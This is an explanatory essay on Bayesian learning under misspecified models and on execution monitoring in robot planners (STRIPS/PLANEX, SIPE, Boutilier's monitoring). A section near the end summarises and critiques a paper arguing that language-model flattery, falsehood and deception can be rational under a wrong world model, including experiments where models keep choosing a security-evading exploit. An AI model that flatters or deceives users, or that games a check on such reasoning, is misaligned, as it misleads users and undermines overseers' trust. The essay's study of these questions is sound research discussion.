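| 0.4 (true, not considered) | 12 | 58% | 0 |

The robot updated correctly. Its record was 298 times more likely under a rate of 0.7 than under 0.8. But Bayes' rule only divides belief among the hypotheses the agent started with, and here both fit the record poorly. Even if all 30 attempts had failed, the odds would have favored 0.7 by about 190,000 to 1.

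### What updating guarantees

*Realizability* is the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth". If realizability holds and the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses, a Bayesian agent's belief normally concentrates on the true one.

Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) shows that without this assumption, belief still ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses under certain conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much richer families of hypotheses and shows that belief concentrates near those closest to the truth, as measured by the information number.

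For a true rate of 0.4, the information number is 0.382 nats against 0.8 and 0.192 nats against 0.7. The log odds of 0.7 over 0.8 therefore grow by the difference, 0.190 per attempt, and reach 5.7 after 30 attempts, which is odds of about 298 to 1. The odds would also grow in favor of 0.7 for any other true rate below about 0.75, because 0.7 would be the closer of the two hypotheses. The theorem does not limit how far the closest hypothesis can be from the true rate.

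The hypothesis closest to the truth may not be the most useful one. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives the example of an agent that can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet gains 1, a wrong one loses 1 and staying out yields 0. The agent thinks the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4, but it is actually 0.6. The 0.4 hypothesis is closer to the truth, with an information number of 0.081 compared with 0.311 for 0.9, so the agent becomes sure of 0.4 and bets on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 per toss but loses 0.2 on average. If it had believed the chance was 0.9, it would have bet on heads and gained 0.2 per toss on average.

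If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, an agent can become almost certain of one of them by chance. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) illustrates this with a fair coin and an agent that gives heads a chance of either 0.45 or 0.55. Each extra head multiplies the odds for 0.55 by 0.55/0.45, and each extra tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which is enough for odds of hundreds of millions to one. At that point, the agent has about an 82% chance of being over 99% sure of one hypothesis. *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) describes the choice between the two as, in effect, a fair coin flip. The lead also keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent will keep moving from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Berk had already shown that belief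 need not converge when the model is wrong.

Updating still limits an agent's prediction loss without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the agent starts by giving a hypothesis probability π, its total loss, measured in nats, can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than ln(1/π). The robot gave 0.7 a probability of 1/2, so its total loss can never be more than 0.69 nats above the loss from predicting with 0.7. But predicting with 0.7 adds, on average, 0.192 nats more loss per attempt than predicting with the true probability. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that without realizability, the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be arbitrarily poor, and it may misidentify what causes what.

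An ordinary Bayesian agent's probabilities can't express the worry that all its hypotheses are wrong. They add up to 1 across those hypotheses, so the agent is certain that one of them is true. The philosopher Gordon Belot accuses Bayesian agents of a related "supreme self-confidence". He shows that, for some problems, agents that are open-minded in an appealing sense fail to converge to the truth on typical sequences of evidence.

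### Checking the fit as well as the ranking

The simplest remedy is to check whether the whole set of hypotheses could plausibly have produced the record. The statistician George Box proposed a *prior predictive check* in 1980. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its prior and simulates a record from it, then counts how often the simulated records are at least as extreme as the real one. For the robot, about 0.03% of simulated records would have 12 or fewer successes.

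In a *posterior predictive check*, which Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern developed in a 1996 paper, the agent draws the hypotheses from its updated beliefs instead. The robot is now 99.7% confident in 0.7, so the figure is about 0.06%. Both checks give the robot evidence that something is wrong, despite its confidence.

The prior and posterior checks can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the robot had also given the true rate of 0.4 a prior probability of 0.1%. The prior check would still raise an alarm, at 0.09%, because the record was surprising given the robot's initial beliefs. But after 30 attempts the robot would give 0.4 a probability of 39%, and the posterior check would return 22%. The robot would then have a hypothesis that explains its results, so it would need to keep updating rather than look for new hypotheses.

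A posterior check is easier to pass because it uses the same data twice, first to adjust beliefs and then to test them. If the robot allowed any constant success rate between 0 and 1, its belief would settle near 0.4, and simulated records would have about 12 successes, so the model would almost certainly pass a check of the total. If the robot had succeeded 12 times in a row and then failed 18 times in a row, a check that counted switches between success and failure would expose the change that a check of the total missed. Only two of the 86,493,225 ways to arrange 12 successes and 18 failures switch just once. The agent therefore has to choose a statistic that its model can't match just by being fitted to the data.

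Some Bayesians object to such checks on principle. They share the usual complaints about p-values, which these checks produce. They also argue that a rational agent should have given some probability to every possibility from the start. If it did, it would only need to update, and rejecting the whole set of possibilities would contradict its own belief that one of them was true.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, reply that no real statistician starts with every possibility. They treat a Bayesian model, including its prior, as a conjecture built from the available parts. The statistician uses the model for as long as it is useful, and compares data simulated from it with the real data to learn how it fails. They think there have been "malign effects on statistical practice" from the idea that statistics ends in the probability that a hypothesis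 is true. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) links this approach to Karl Popper's view that scientists should repeatedly try to refute their theories.

The reply seems right for any agent with a limited set of hypotheses. The objection describes an agent that doesn't need the check, but the robot does need it. The robot also doesn't have to replace its beliefs with a p-value. The check can only show that its probabilities may be a poor guide to its next action, and the robot still has to find a better hypothesis.

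### Keeping an improbable hypothesis in reserve

Another remedy is to include more hypotheses at the start, even ones that seem very unlikely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, a leading defender of Bayesian methods, wrote in a draft chapter called *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* that the usual task of inference is to find the most likely of "a given set of hypotheses". The finished book, *Probability Theory*, gives an example of how a very improbable hypothesis can become plausible again, in the section *Multiple hypothesis testing*.

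A machine has filled a large box with widgets. The inspector gives odds of 10 to 1 that 1/6 of them are defective rather than 1/3. He also gives a probability of one in a million that the machine has broken down completely and 99% are defective. He then tests widgets from the box, and every one is defective. The table shows his beliefs, calculated from these starting values.

| Bad widgets in a row | 1/6 defective | 1/3 defective | 99% defective |
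|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 38.4% | 61.5% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 90.4% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 62.6% | 36.8% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

For the first eight widgets, the evidence seems to favour the hypothesis that 1/3 are defective. But each bad widget is 2.97 times as probable under the 99% hypothesis as under the 1/3 hypothesis, so eleven bad widgets are enough to overcome starting odds of about 91,000 to 1 in favour of 1/3. If the inspector had left out the 99% hypothesis, he would have been 99% sure of 1/3 after ten bad widgets, even though ten in a row has a probability of 1 in 59,049 under the 1/3 hypothesis.

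The robot's evidence is weaker. If it had given the true rate of 0.4 a prior of one in a million and split the rest between 0.7 and 0.8, it would need about 68 attempts before 0.4 became as probable as 0.7. After its 30 attempts, it would still give 0.4 a probability of 0.06%. With a prior of 1%, the probability after 30 attempts would be 86%. An agent with little time must therefore give a serious hazard a reasonable probability at the start, not just a nonzero one.

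This solution also requires someone to think of the right hypothesis. *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's book, says that if an agent's probabilities don't match reality, it can only revise its premises. The review also repeats Jaynes's point, taken from Harold Jeffreys, that induction is most valuable when it turns out wrong, because that is the only time a scientist learns something fundamentally new.

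### Can an agent consider every hypothesis?

An agent could add a *catch-all* hypothesis, meaning "something else". To update on it, the agent must assign a probability to each result if something else is true. It could treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives each total from 0 to 30 successes a probability of 1/31. The robot's 12 successes are then about 70 times as probable under the catch-all as under 0.7. From a prior of 1%, the catch-all rises to 58%, while a hypothesis of exactly 0.4 would rise to 86%. The catch-all rises less because it spreads probability evenly over all 31 totals, including many far from 12.

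This catch-all also covers only constant success rates, so it would miss an opponent who attacked the valuable waypoints but left the total unchanged. Once the catch-all becomes probable, the robot still has to work out what the "something else" is before it can plan around it.

The most ambitious catch-all is the *Solomonoff prior*. It is defined by running a program chosen by coin flips on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An ℓ-bit program has probability 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight. An agent with this prior predicts almost as well as any computable predictor. Its total log loss exceeds that of a predictor with an ℓ-bit program by at most ℓ ln 2 nats.

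That loss can be large for an agent with a short plan. If the gravel hypothesis takes 50 more bits to describe than the robot's own model, it starts with a disadvantage of 50 × 0.693 = 34.7 nats. Even severe gravel provides only 0.382 nats of evidence per attempt, so the robot would need about 91 attempts before the two hypotheses were equally probable. The Solomonoff prior also cannot be computed exactly.

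Good predictions don't guarantee good actions either. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, uses this prior to choose its actions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known results on how well AIXI acts still assume realizability. Its predictions have bounded loss even if the world isn't computable, but nobody has shown that its actions would be good in such a world.

An agent that is part of its environment can't hold every hypothesis, for three further reasons. First, a complete model of the environment would have to include the agent, and therefore a complete copy of the model itself. Second, the agent's predictions may change what they describe. For example, no map of an unfinished road's final route can be right if the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Third, the agent may know the rules that govern the world without being able to work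 out what they imply. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, and the agent may not be able to calculate it.

Researchers have partly solved the second problem for agents that predict each other. *Reflective oracles* are imaginary devices that answer questions about such agents and randomise when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. But agents that use them need unlimited computing power. Infra-Bayesianism does not need a complete hypothesis, because its hypotheses can leave part of the world undescribed.

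### How an agent's actions can hide the error

In the examples so far, the agent at least saw evidence that didn't fit its wrong hypothesis. An agent's actions can prevent even that, because they determine what evidence it sees. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the term *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to describe this situation. The agent takes the best action according to its beliefs, and its beliefs are concentrated on the hypotheses that best fit the data this action produces. The agent then has no reason to change either its action or its beliefs.

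One of their examples concerns a worker who misunderstands income tax. In Lanzani's version, the worker can earn 1 unit and pay tax at an average rate of 1/4, or earn 2 units and pay an average rate of 1/2. Earning 2 also takes extra effort, which counts as a loss of 0.4, so the lower income is worth 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 and the higher one 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The worker assumes the tax rate is the same at every income. When earning 2, the worker pays half in tax and concludes that an income of 1 would leave only 0.5. That is less than 0.6, so the worker keeps working too hard.

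Trying the lower income doesn't help. The worker then pays a quarter of it in tax and assumes the higher income would be worth 2 × 0.75 − 0.4 = 1.1. The worker prefers the higher income as long as the estimated tax rate is below 0.6, and any mix of experience with the two incomes gives an estimate between 1/4 and 1/2. More data therefore can't correct the choice while the worker considers only flat rates. A predictive check could reveal the mistake by comparing the tax rates at the two incomes, but only if the worker had tried both.

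Suppose the worker always earns 2, and the tax bills vary randomly by as much as the worker expects. The hypothesis of a flat rate of 1/2 then predicts the bills for that income perfectly. No test of those bills could detect the error, however sensitive the test or long the record, because the worker is wrong about what would happen at an income the worker doesn't choose.

An agent with a wrong model may also never settle on one action. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that earlier general results assumed that the agent's actions converge, though sometimes they don't.

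### Becoming more cautious as unexplained evidence grows

Lanzani proposes a way for an agent to use its hypotheses without fully trusting them. For each hypothesis h, the agent imagines an opponent who can replace h with a nearby distribution q, as in Hansen and Sargent's robust control. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h) × min over q of ( E_q[payoff] + I(q, h)/λ ),

where P(h) is the agent's belief in h. The number λ measures its concern that all its hypotheses are wrong. It plays the part of 1/θ in Hansen and Sargent's formula, so a higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

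Hansen and Sargent's agent has a fixed level of concern. In Lanzani's model, the concern depends on how well the hypotheses explain the record:

λ = (1/ct) × ln( likelihood of the best unrestricted explanation / likelihood of the agent's best hypothesis ),

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a positive constant. For the robot, the best constant success rate is 0.4, and the best rate it considers is 0.7. The record is 318 times as probable under 0.4, so λ is ln 318/(30c), or 0.192/c. With 21 successes instead of 12, a rate of 0.7 would have fitted perfectly and λ would have been zero. Unlike a rule that looks only at the length of the record, this one distinguishes a robot whose attempts mostly fail from one that does as well as predicted.

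For Lanzani's bettor, the unexplained evidence averages 0.081 nats per toss in the long run. The bettor prefers betting on tails to staying out only while λ is below ln 1.5, or 0.405. If c is less than 0.2, λ ends up above this limit, so the bettor stops betting and stops losing money. If the true chance of heads had been 0.4, λ would have shrunk towards zero and the bettor would have kept winning.

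Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, some value of c gives the agent both kinds of protection. In the long run, it does almost as well as it could guarantee in the worst case, even if all its hypotheses are wrong. If one of them is right or nearly right, it also does almost as well as possible. If the agent divided the total unexplained evidence by √t instead of t, even a small misfit would eventually make its concern grow without limit. If it divided by t², its concern would vanish and it would go back to losing bets. Lanzani shows that any rule that is consistently much harsher or much more lenient than dividing by t fails in some problems.

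These guarantees apply to average payoffs over unlimited time, so they don't cover a robot with 30 attempts. The right c also depends on the problem. The theorem requires the same hypothesis to fit best whatever the agent does, which excludes many problems where an agent must try different actions to learn what they yield. It also assumes that each action has fixed outcome probabilities, so it doesn't cover change points.

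The rule can free the worker from the tax trap only if something about the tax bills looks wrong. In Lanzani's version, the worker expects the random part of the tax rate to have a variance of 2, but the true variance is 1. This leaves about 0.1 nats of unexplained evidence per bill. Doubling the income quadruples the variance of the tax bill, so a concerned worker sees the higher income as riskier. Once λ exceeds about 0.03, a worker in the trap prefers the lower income. The worker escapes because of a mistake about random variation, without discovering that the tax rate rises with income. If the worker had the variance right, λ would fall to zero and the worker would stay in the trap.

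Lanzani compares this with a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, who found that about 40% of people had beliefs that matched the flat-rate simplification, but 20% fewer acted on it. One would expect this if some people don't fully trust their own model, though Lanzani accepts that the data could have other explanations.

Concern about a wrong model can also make behaviour worse. In another example, a buyer doesn't realise that sellers who ask for more tend to have better goods, and so bids too low. When the buyer notices that the model doesn't fit, the safest response is to bid even less, because a bid of zero risks nothing.

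In other cases, the agent alternates between policies. Lanzani describes a central bank whose model predicts the results of a conservative policy well but underestimates how much an aggressive policy makes inflation vary. While the bank is conservative, its model fits the data, and its concern that the model is wrong falls until it tries the aggressive policy. The results then surprise it, its concern rises, and it returns to the conservative policy. An agent in this cycle repeatedly detects a problem but never adds the missing fact to its model.

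### Do language models get stuck in this way?

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Esponda and Pouzo's theory to AI systems. They argue that flattery, false statements and deception by language models can be rational responses to a wrong model of the world.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Agreement earns a reward with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H, but the agent assumes that the two must add up to 1. Suppose p_S is actually 0.7 and p_H is 0.9. An agent that always agrees earns a reward 70% of the time, concludes that correction would earn one only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects earns a reward 90% of the time and keeps correcting. Both habits are Berk–Nash equilibria, although correction earns a reward more often.

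If p_H and p_S are both below 0.5, taking either action makes the other look better, so the agent alternates. If p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it, only honesty can persist. If the agent could learn the two probabilities separately, p_H would only need to be larger than p_S for honesty to persist.

The second theorem is about deception, which brings the agent more reward than honesty if it succeeds and much less if it is caught. The agent's estimate of the chance of getting caught is limited to a fixed range. If even the highest value in this range is low enough to justify deception, the agent will keep deceiving, however often it gets caught. If even the lowest value is too high, it will always be honest. If the range includes both kinds of values, an agent that is honest learns nothing about the risk, so its honesty depends on beliefs it never tests.

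These conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the theorems don't show that language models satisfy those assumptions. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can't treat honesty and agreement as separate, which they call a representative simplification. They don't measure such a limit inside a language model.

The researchers tested the predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the first experiment, each model chose 50 times between agreeing with a false statement and correcting it. Before each choice, it saw its last ten choices and their rewards. The researchers varied the probabilities of reward for agreeing and for correcting over a 10-by-10 grid and repeated each combination ten times. The models mostly corrected the statement when only correcting was likely to be rewarded, and mostly agreed when only agreeing was. When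 neither was likely to be rewarded, they switched often, as the theory predicts.

But much simpler behaviour could produce a similar pattern. An agent that repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure would also alternate often when both actions usually fail, without any belief about whether the probabilities add up to 1. A learner with a correct model that explored too little could also get stuck on agreement when both actions are usually rewarded. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models had the particular wrong belief described in the theorem.

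In the second experiment, honesty always earned a reward of 10, while an exploit earned 100 if it succeeded and −100 if security caught it. The exploit has a higher expected reward than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Models in the "overconfident" group kept choosing the exploit almost every time, even as that chance approached 100%. Xu and colleagues take this to confirm that an agent's prior beliefs can lock it into deception.

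However, those beliefs came from written instructions. The prompt for the overconfident models put the risk below 10% and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The prompt for the pessimistic models put the risk above 90% and made safety their highest priority, and they almost never tried the exploit. These results show that the models followed their instructions despite the evidence, but they don't show that ordinary training gives a model beliefs it cannot revise.

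A third group had instructions to estimate the risk from the results but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These models used the exploit less as the risk rose, but in many cases they still used it some of the time when the risk was above 45%. The ten-step memory may explain part of this. After ten honest choices, a model's memory no longer contains any record of getting caught, whereas the theorems describe an agent that accumulates evidence indefinitely.

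Xu and colleagues recommend designing AI systems so that they can't form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions. In their second theorem, this keeps the agent honest at any level of risk, but it works by preventing the agent from learning. With pessimistic models, the agent avoided the exploit even when the true chance of getting caught was zero. A robot with a similarly pessimistic prior about gravel would avoid a gravel route forever, even if the ground there was firm.

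## How do planners and robots check that a plan is working?

Robots that follow a step-by-step plan usually check after each step whether the facts the plan relies on are true. This is simpler than a predictive check and finds many faults without statistics, but it works less well when the results of an action are partly random.

### Shakey's triangle tables

Shakey was a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970. Its planner, STRIPS, described each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before the robot can act, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how PLANEX used a *triangle table*, which records each step's preconditions and where they come from.

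In one of their examples, the robot is in room R1 and must fetch a box from room R2. Door D1 joins these rooms, and door D2 joins R2 to a third room, R3. The plan has two steps. This is its triangle table, with only the facts that the plan needs:

| | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go through D1 into R2 | Robot in R1; D1 joins R1 and R2 | | |
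| Step 2: push the box through D1 into R1 | Box in R2; D1 joins R1 and R2 | Robot in R2 | |
| Goal | | | Box in R1 |

The robot can start from a given step if everything that step and the later ones need is already true, apart from what those steps will bring about themselves. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a *kernel*. The kernel for step 2 is that the robot and the box are both in R2 and that D1 joins R1 and R2. PLANEX checks the goal first and then works backwards through the kernels until it finds one that is true. After the robot has attempted step 1, for example, it could find any of these situations:

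| What the robot finds | Latest true kernel | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and box both in R2 | Step 2 | Pushes the box |
| Robot still in R1, box in R2 | Step 1 | Repeats step 1 |
| Box already in R1 | Goal | Stops |
| Box in R3 | None | Asks STRIPS for a new plan |

PLANEX uses a generalised version of the plan that fixes only the box and its destination. If the robot strays into R3, it can therefore reuse step 1 with door D2 to reach the box.

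*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces an imagined run in which a robot must push three boxes together using a model with three mistakes. The robot bumps into a box that isn't in its model, adds it and retries the step. It then finds that another box isn't at its position in the model but is already next to its target, so PLANEX skips that push. Finally, a door that should be open is shut, and no kernel is true. PLANEX then gives STRIPS every kernel as a possible goal, because a short detour back to the old plan is often enough.

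These repairs work if the actions do what the model says. Fritz (2005) points out in the survey *Execution Monitoring* that PLANEX can repeat a step forever if the model gives an action an effect it never has. Suppose door D1 is jammed, but the robot senses only that it is still in R1. The kernel for step 1 remains true, so PLANEX keeps sending the robot to the door.

SIPE, a planner from the 1980s, also recorded the purpose of each action. According to Fritz, it noted how long each effect had to last and marked the assumptions behind the plan, so it could tell whether an unexpected event mattered. If it mattered, SIPE chose from eight rules for changing the plan, and often kept much of the original. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) explains that SIPE received news as ready-made statements, such as "the box is in R3". This avoided the difficult problem of deriving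 them from sensor readings.

### Is the remaining plan still the best one?

A plan can still reach its goal after a better one becomes available. Suppose a delivery robot can take a bridge at a cost of 10 or a tunnel at a cost of 12, and chooses the bridge. If the cost of the tunnel then falls to 8, every precondition of the bridge plan is still true, so PLANEX would keep following that plan.

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, developed a way to check whether a plan is still the best one while it is being carried out. They first describe the older test of whether a plan is still valid in terms of *regression*, which means working backwards from the goal to find what must be true now for the remaining steps to succeed. They then also apply regression to costs. While searching for the best plan, their planner saves the alternatives it rejected, including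 those that were impossible at the time. For each one, it stores a formula for the cost and the conditions that would make the alternative possible.

When something unexpected happens, the robot recalculates only the formulas affected by the change. If the tunnel's cost changes to 8, for example, the robot recalculates the formulas that include the tunnel, but it can ignore a change to a road that appears in none of them. In simulated failures, recalculating was about 100 times as fast on average as making a new plan. Speed matters in robot soccer, which partly motivated the work, because the robots receive a new picture of the game about ten times a second.

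If the plan passes this check, no better plan exists according to the model, but a plan that fails may still be the best one. Many of the saved alternatives are unfinished plans with optimistic cost estimates, and one that looks better may turn out to be worse or never reach the goal. The robot can only find out by planning further, so it sometimes replans for no benefit.

### Checking durations and sensor readings

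A robot can't always observe directly whether an action is working. In *Using Learned Action Models in Execution Monitoring*, Fox, Gough and Long (2006) studied a small robot that turned on the spot and took photographs for a panorama. Its sonar and wheel sensors couldn't detect a failed turn directly, so the researchers had to infer it from the pattern of readings.

One method trains a *hidden Markov model* on 50 normal runs. In such a model, the robot passes through a series of states that can't be observed directly, and each state produces certain readings with certain probabilities. For a new run, the method estimates the most likely series of states and calculates its probability, given the readings so far. It adds up how far this probability falls outside the range of the training runs and raises an alarm if the total gets too high. A separate check measures how long the robot has spent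 in each state, to detect phases that last too long or end too soon.

Fox and colleagues then caused errors in 40 runs.

| Error (ten runs each) | Caught by probability | Caught by time in each state | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio connection lost | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Robot blocked | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Robot slowed by friction | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Front propped up, wheels turning in the air | 1 | 2 | 3 |
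| Total | 24 | 30 | 33 |

When the robot was stuck, its sensor readings were usually more probable than in normal runs, because repeated readings are easily explained by the robot staying in one state. An alarm that reacted only to improbable readings would have missed these failures. The propped-up robot was hard to detect because its wheel sensors still recorded a turn and its sonar was too imprecise to show that it hadn't turned.

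The researchers chose their alarm thresholds after looking at another 20 normal runs. Even so, two of those runs exceeded the probability threshold and one exceeded the threshold for time in each state. False alarms would probably occur more often in new runs.

### Which expectations should the agent check?

*Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) distinguishes six kinds of expectation. The table applies them to a robot that must switch on beacon A, cross a bridge and switch on beacon B.

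| Expectation | What the agent checks | A failure it catches | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Effects of the last action and preconditions of the next | Beacon A doesn't come on | Misses it if someone switches A off later |
| State | Everything the model predicts about the current situation | Someone switches A off later | Also reacts to mud that isn't on the route |
| Informed | Everything the plan has achieved so far | Someone switches A off later | Misses a collapsed bridge, because the plan didn't build it |
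| Goal regression | Everything the remaining steps and the goal need | The bridge collapses before the robot gets there | Requires a known goal and a complete plan |
| Goldilocks | Everything needed to complete the plan with all its effects | The same, even if nobody has stated the goal | May protect effects that nobody wanted |
| Metacognitive | The agent's own reasoning | It finds a discrepancy but no explanation | An expert has to write the expectations |

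A *discrepancy* is a difference between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed. Fritz notes that goal regression is the same idea as PLANEX's kernels. Goal regression requires the fewest observations, while state expectations require the most. Immediate expectations take little effort to check, but an agent that relies on them can finish its plan without reaching the goal.

Metacognitive expectations are meant to detect faults in the model itself. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops much sooner than expected because of a mechanical fault. The car detects the discrepancy but can't explain it, which prompts it to examine its model.

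### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking a precondition takes time or money, so checking every one at every step may use more than it saves. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier treats each check as a decision, taking into account both the time or money it requires and its expected benefit.

Suppose a robot can find out, just before step 2, whether that step is still possible. With values from one of Boutilier's test problems, switching to another plan at that point is worth 8, whereas trying step 2 and failing leaves the robot with only 5. A warning is therefore worth 3. If the check is perfectly reliable and the chance that the step has become impossible is P, then

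value of checking = P × (8 − 5) = 3P.

The check has a penalty of 0.5, so it is worthwhile if P is more than 1/6. At P = 10%, the expected gain from checking is only 0.3, so the robot should go ahead without looking.

Checking sooner could be worth more, because the best alternative at step 1 is worth 12. But a problem may appear after an early check, or disappear before it matters, like a traffic jam that clears. Checks can also be wrong. The best time to check therefore depends on all the later chances to check.

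Boutilier expresses this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent can't see the true state and has to act on how likely each possible state is. Solving it exactly took 9,608 seconds for a three-step plan, because the number of possible states doubles with every precondition. Boutilier's approximation treats each precondition as if it were the only one that could fail and then combines the answers. It took 5.78 seconds, and the value of its decisions was on average within 5% of the best possible and at worst about 17% below it.

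The simplest way to combine the answers is to abandon the plan if any single precondition justifies it. But an agent that does this can stay with a plan that has several moderate risks, because none is serious enough on its own. In a five-step problem, adjusting for the combined risk improved results by nearly 11% on average in the range where it helped most.

The method requires the agent to know how likely each precondition is to fail. If a hazard is missing from the model, the agent gives it a probability of zero and so has no reason, under the formula, to look for it.

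### Why one outcome can't separate luck from error

These checks can raise false alarms when actions have random outcomes. If the robot with 30 attempts used a model in which every attempt succeeds, every failure would count as a discrepancy. With a true success rate of 0.8, the robot would raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%.

The model could instead list failure as a possible outcome. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues explain that any outcome on the list then satisfies immediate expectations. The robot would therefore raise no alarm even if all 30 attempts failed. Their version of goal regression uses probabilities, but only to estimate whether the rest of the plan will need a particular fact, and it assumes that all listed outcomes are equally likely. It doesn't test whether outcomes occur as often as the model predicts.

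Repeating a failed step, as PLANEX does, has the same problem. If each try succeeds with probability 0.8, three tries are enough 99.2% of the time, but if the action can't succeed, trying again achieves nothing. A single failure looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the robot has to compare several outcomes with the model's probabilities.

### Searching for the places where the model is wrong

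A robot's model may be accurate in most situations and badly wrong in a few. *Detecting and Correcting Model Anomalies in Subspaces of Robot Planning Domains* (Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons, 2015) presents a monitor that looks for those few. The monitor describes each action and its circumstances by a list of numbers called *features*, such as positions and speeds. Each action is a point in a *feature space*, where similar actions lie close together. The monitor stores each point with the model's prediction and the actual outcome, and searches for regions where the outcomes don't fit the predictions.

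For any region R, it calculates

anom(R) = max over shifts of ∏ P(outcome | shifted model) / P(outcome | model),

where the product runs over the actions in R and a shift moves all the model's predictions in R by the same amount. This is a likelihood ratio that compares the model with the best-fitting shift.

Adding more regions would always allow a closer fit, so the monitor charges a penalty for each one. It looks for the set of regions with the highest value of

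Σ ( ln anom(R) − λ ), where λ = ln( P(R is normal) / P(R is anomalous) ).

These are prior probabilities, so the rarer anomalies are, the higher the penalty. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the regions found earlier, plus a small one around the latest action.
2. Take the regions in order, beginning with the most anomalous, and adjust the shape and position of each to increase anom(R). Each action can count towards only one region.
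3. Keep a region if ln anom(R) is at least λ.
4. Correct the model's predictions inside the regions that remain.

If the model predicts an average result of μ in a region and the best-fitting shift is δ, the corrected prediction is μ + cδ, where c is the monitor's confidence that the region is anomalous. To estimate c, the researchers generate results from the original model and see how often the search finds an equally high score by chance. The search improves regions one at a time, so it may settle on a set that is only locally the best.

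Mendoza and colleagues tested the monitor in a version of robot soccer called *keepaway*, in which one team passes the ball and the other tries to intercept it. The robot with the ball chose the pass with the highest predicted chance of success, using a model that compared how soon each side could reach the ball. The monitor described each possible interception by five numbers: two for the opponent's position relative to the ball, two for its velocity relative to the ball, and one for the ball's speed.

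A robot has little time to learn about an opponent during a match, since a 20-minute game allows an estimated 540 passes at most, and fewer in practice. In a detailed physics simulation, the corrected model reduced failed passes by about 40% within the first few hundred passes, but by only about 10% over the first 50. If half of all passes had failed before, a 40% reduction would mean that 30% still failed. A shorter test with real robots showed a similar trend, although fewer passes succeeded both with and without the monitor.

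Besides detecting surprising opponents, the monitor's regions helped the designers find mistakes that had been in the model from the start. Some were in the calculation of how long a robot takes to reach the ball. Others came from assuming that success depends only on the difference between the two sides' arrival times.

The experiment compared the corrected model only with the original one, so it shows that the monitor helps, but not that searching for regions works better than other ways of learning from the same passes.

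### When the total looks normal

A search by region can find a hazard even when the overall success rate matches the model's prediction. Suppose the robot makes 30 attempts, six at each of the five junctions on its route. It succeeds 24 times, as the model predicted, but all six failures occur at the third junction.

As with the opponent who blocked only valuable waypoints, a test of the total would find nothing wrong, and neither would CUSUM if the robot visits the junctions in rotation. But the chance that all six attempts at the third junction fail is 0.2⁶, or 1 in 15,625. Six failures at any other junction would have looked just as suspicious, so the chance of this happening at some junction is about

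5 × 0.2⁶ = 0.032%, or 1 in 3,125.

The region search would also detect the problem. The explanation that best fits the six failures is that attempts at this junction never succeed. The failures would then have a probability of 1, so anom(R) = 1/0.2⁶ = 15,625 and ln anom(R) = 9.66. If one junction in 100 has a hazard, the penalty λ is ln 99 = 4.60, and the robot keeps the region because 9.66 is larger. With a confidence of 0.5, it would lower its predicted chance of success there from 0.8 to 0.4, and with a confidence near 1, it would predict almost certain failure.

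The gambler who bets against the model can find the hazard with the method of mixtures. He sets aside a fifth of his money for each junction and bets it on that junction's success rate being 0.4. The share for the third junction triples six times, from 0.2 to 0.2 × 3⁶ = 145.8, which exceeds the threshold of 100 for rejecting the model.

The problem did not show because the other four junctions succeeded in all 24 attempts, while the model predicted about 19 successes.

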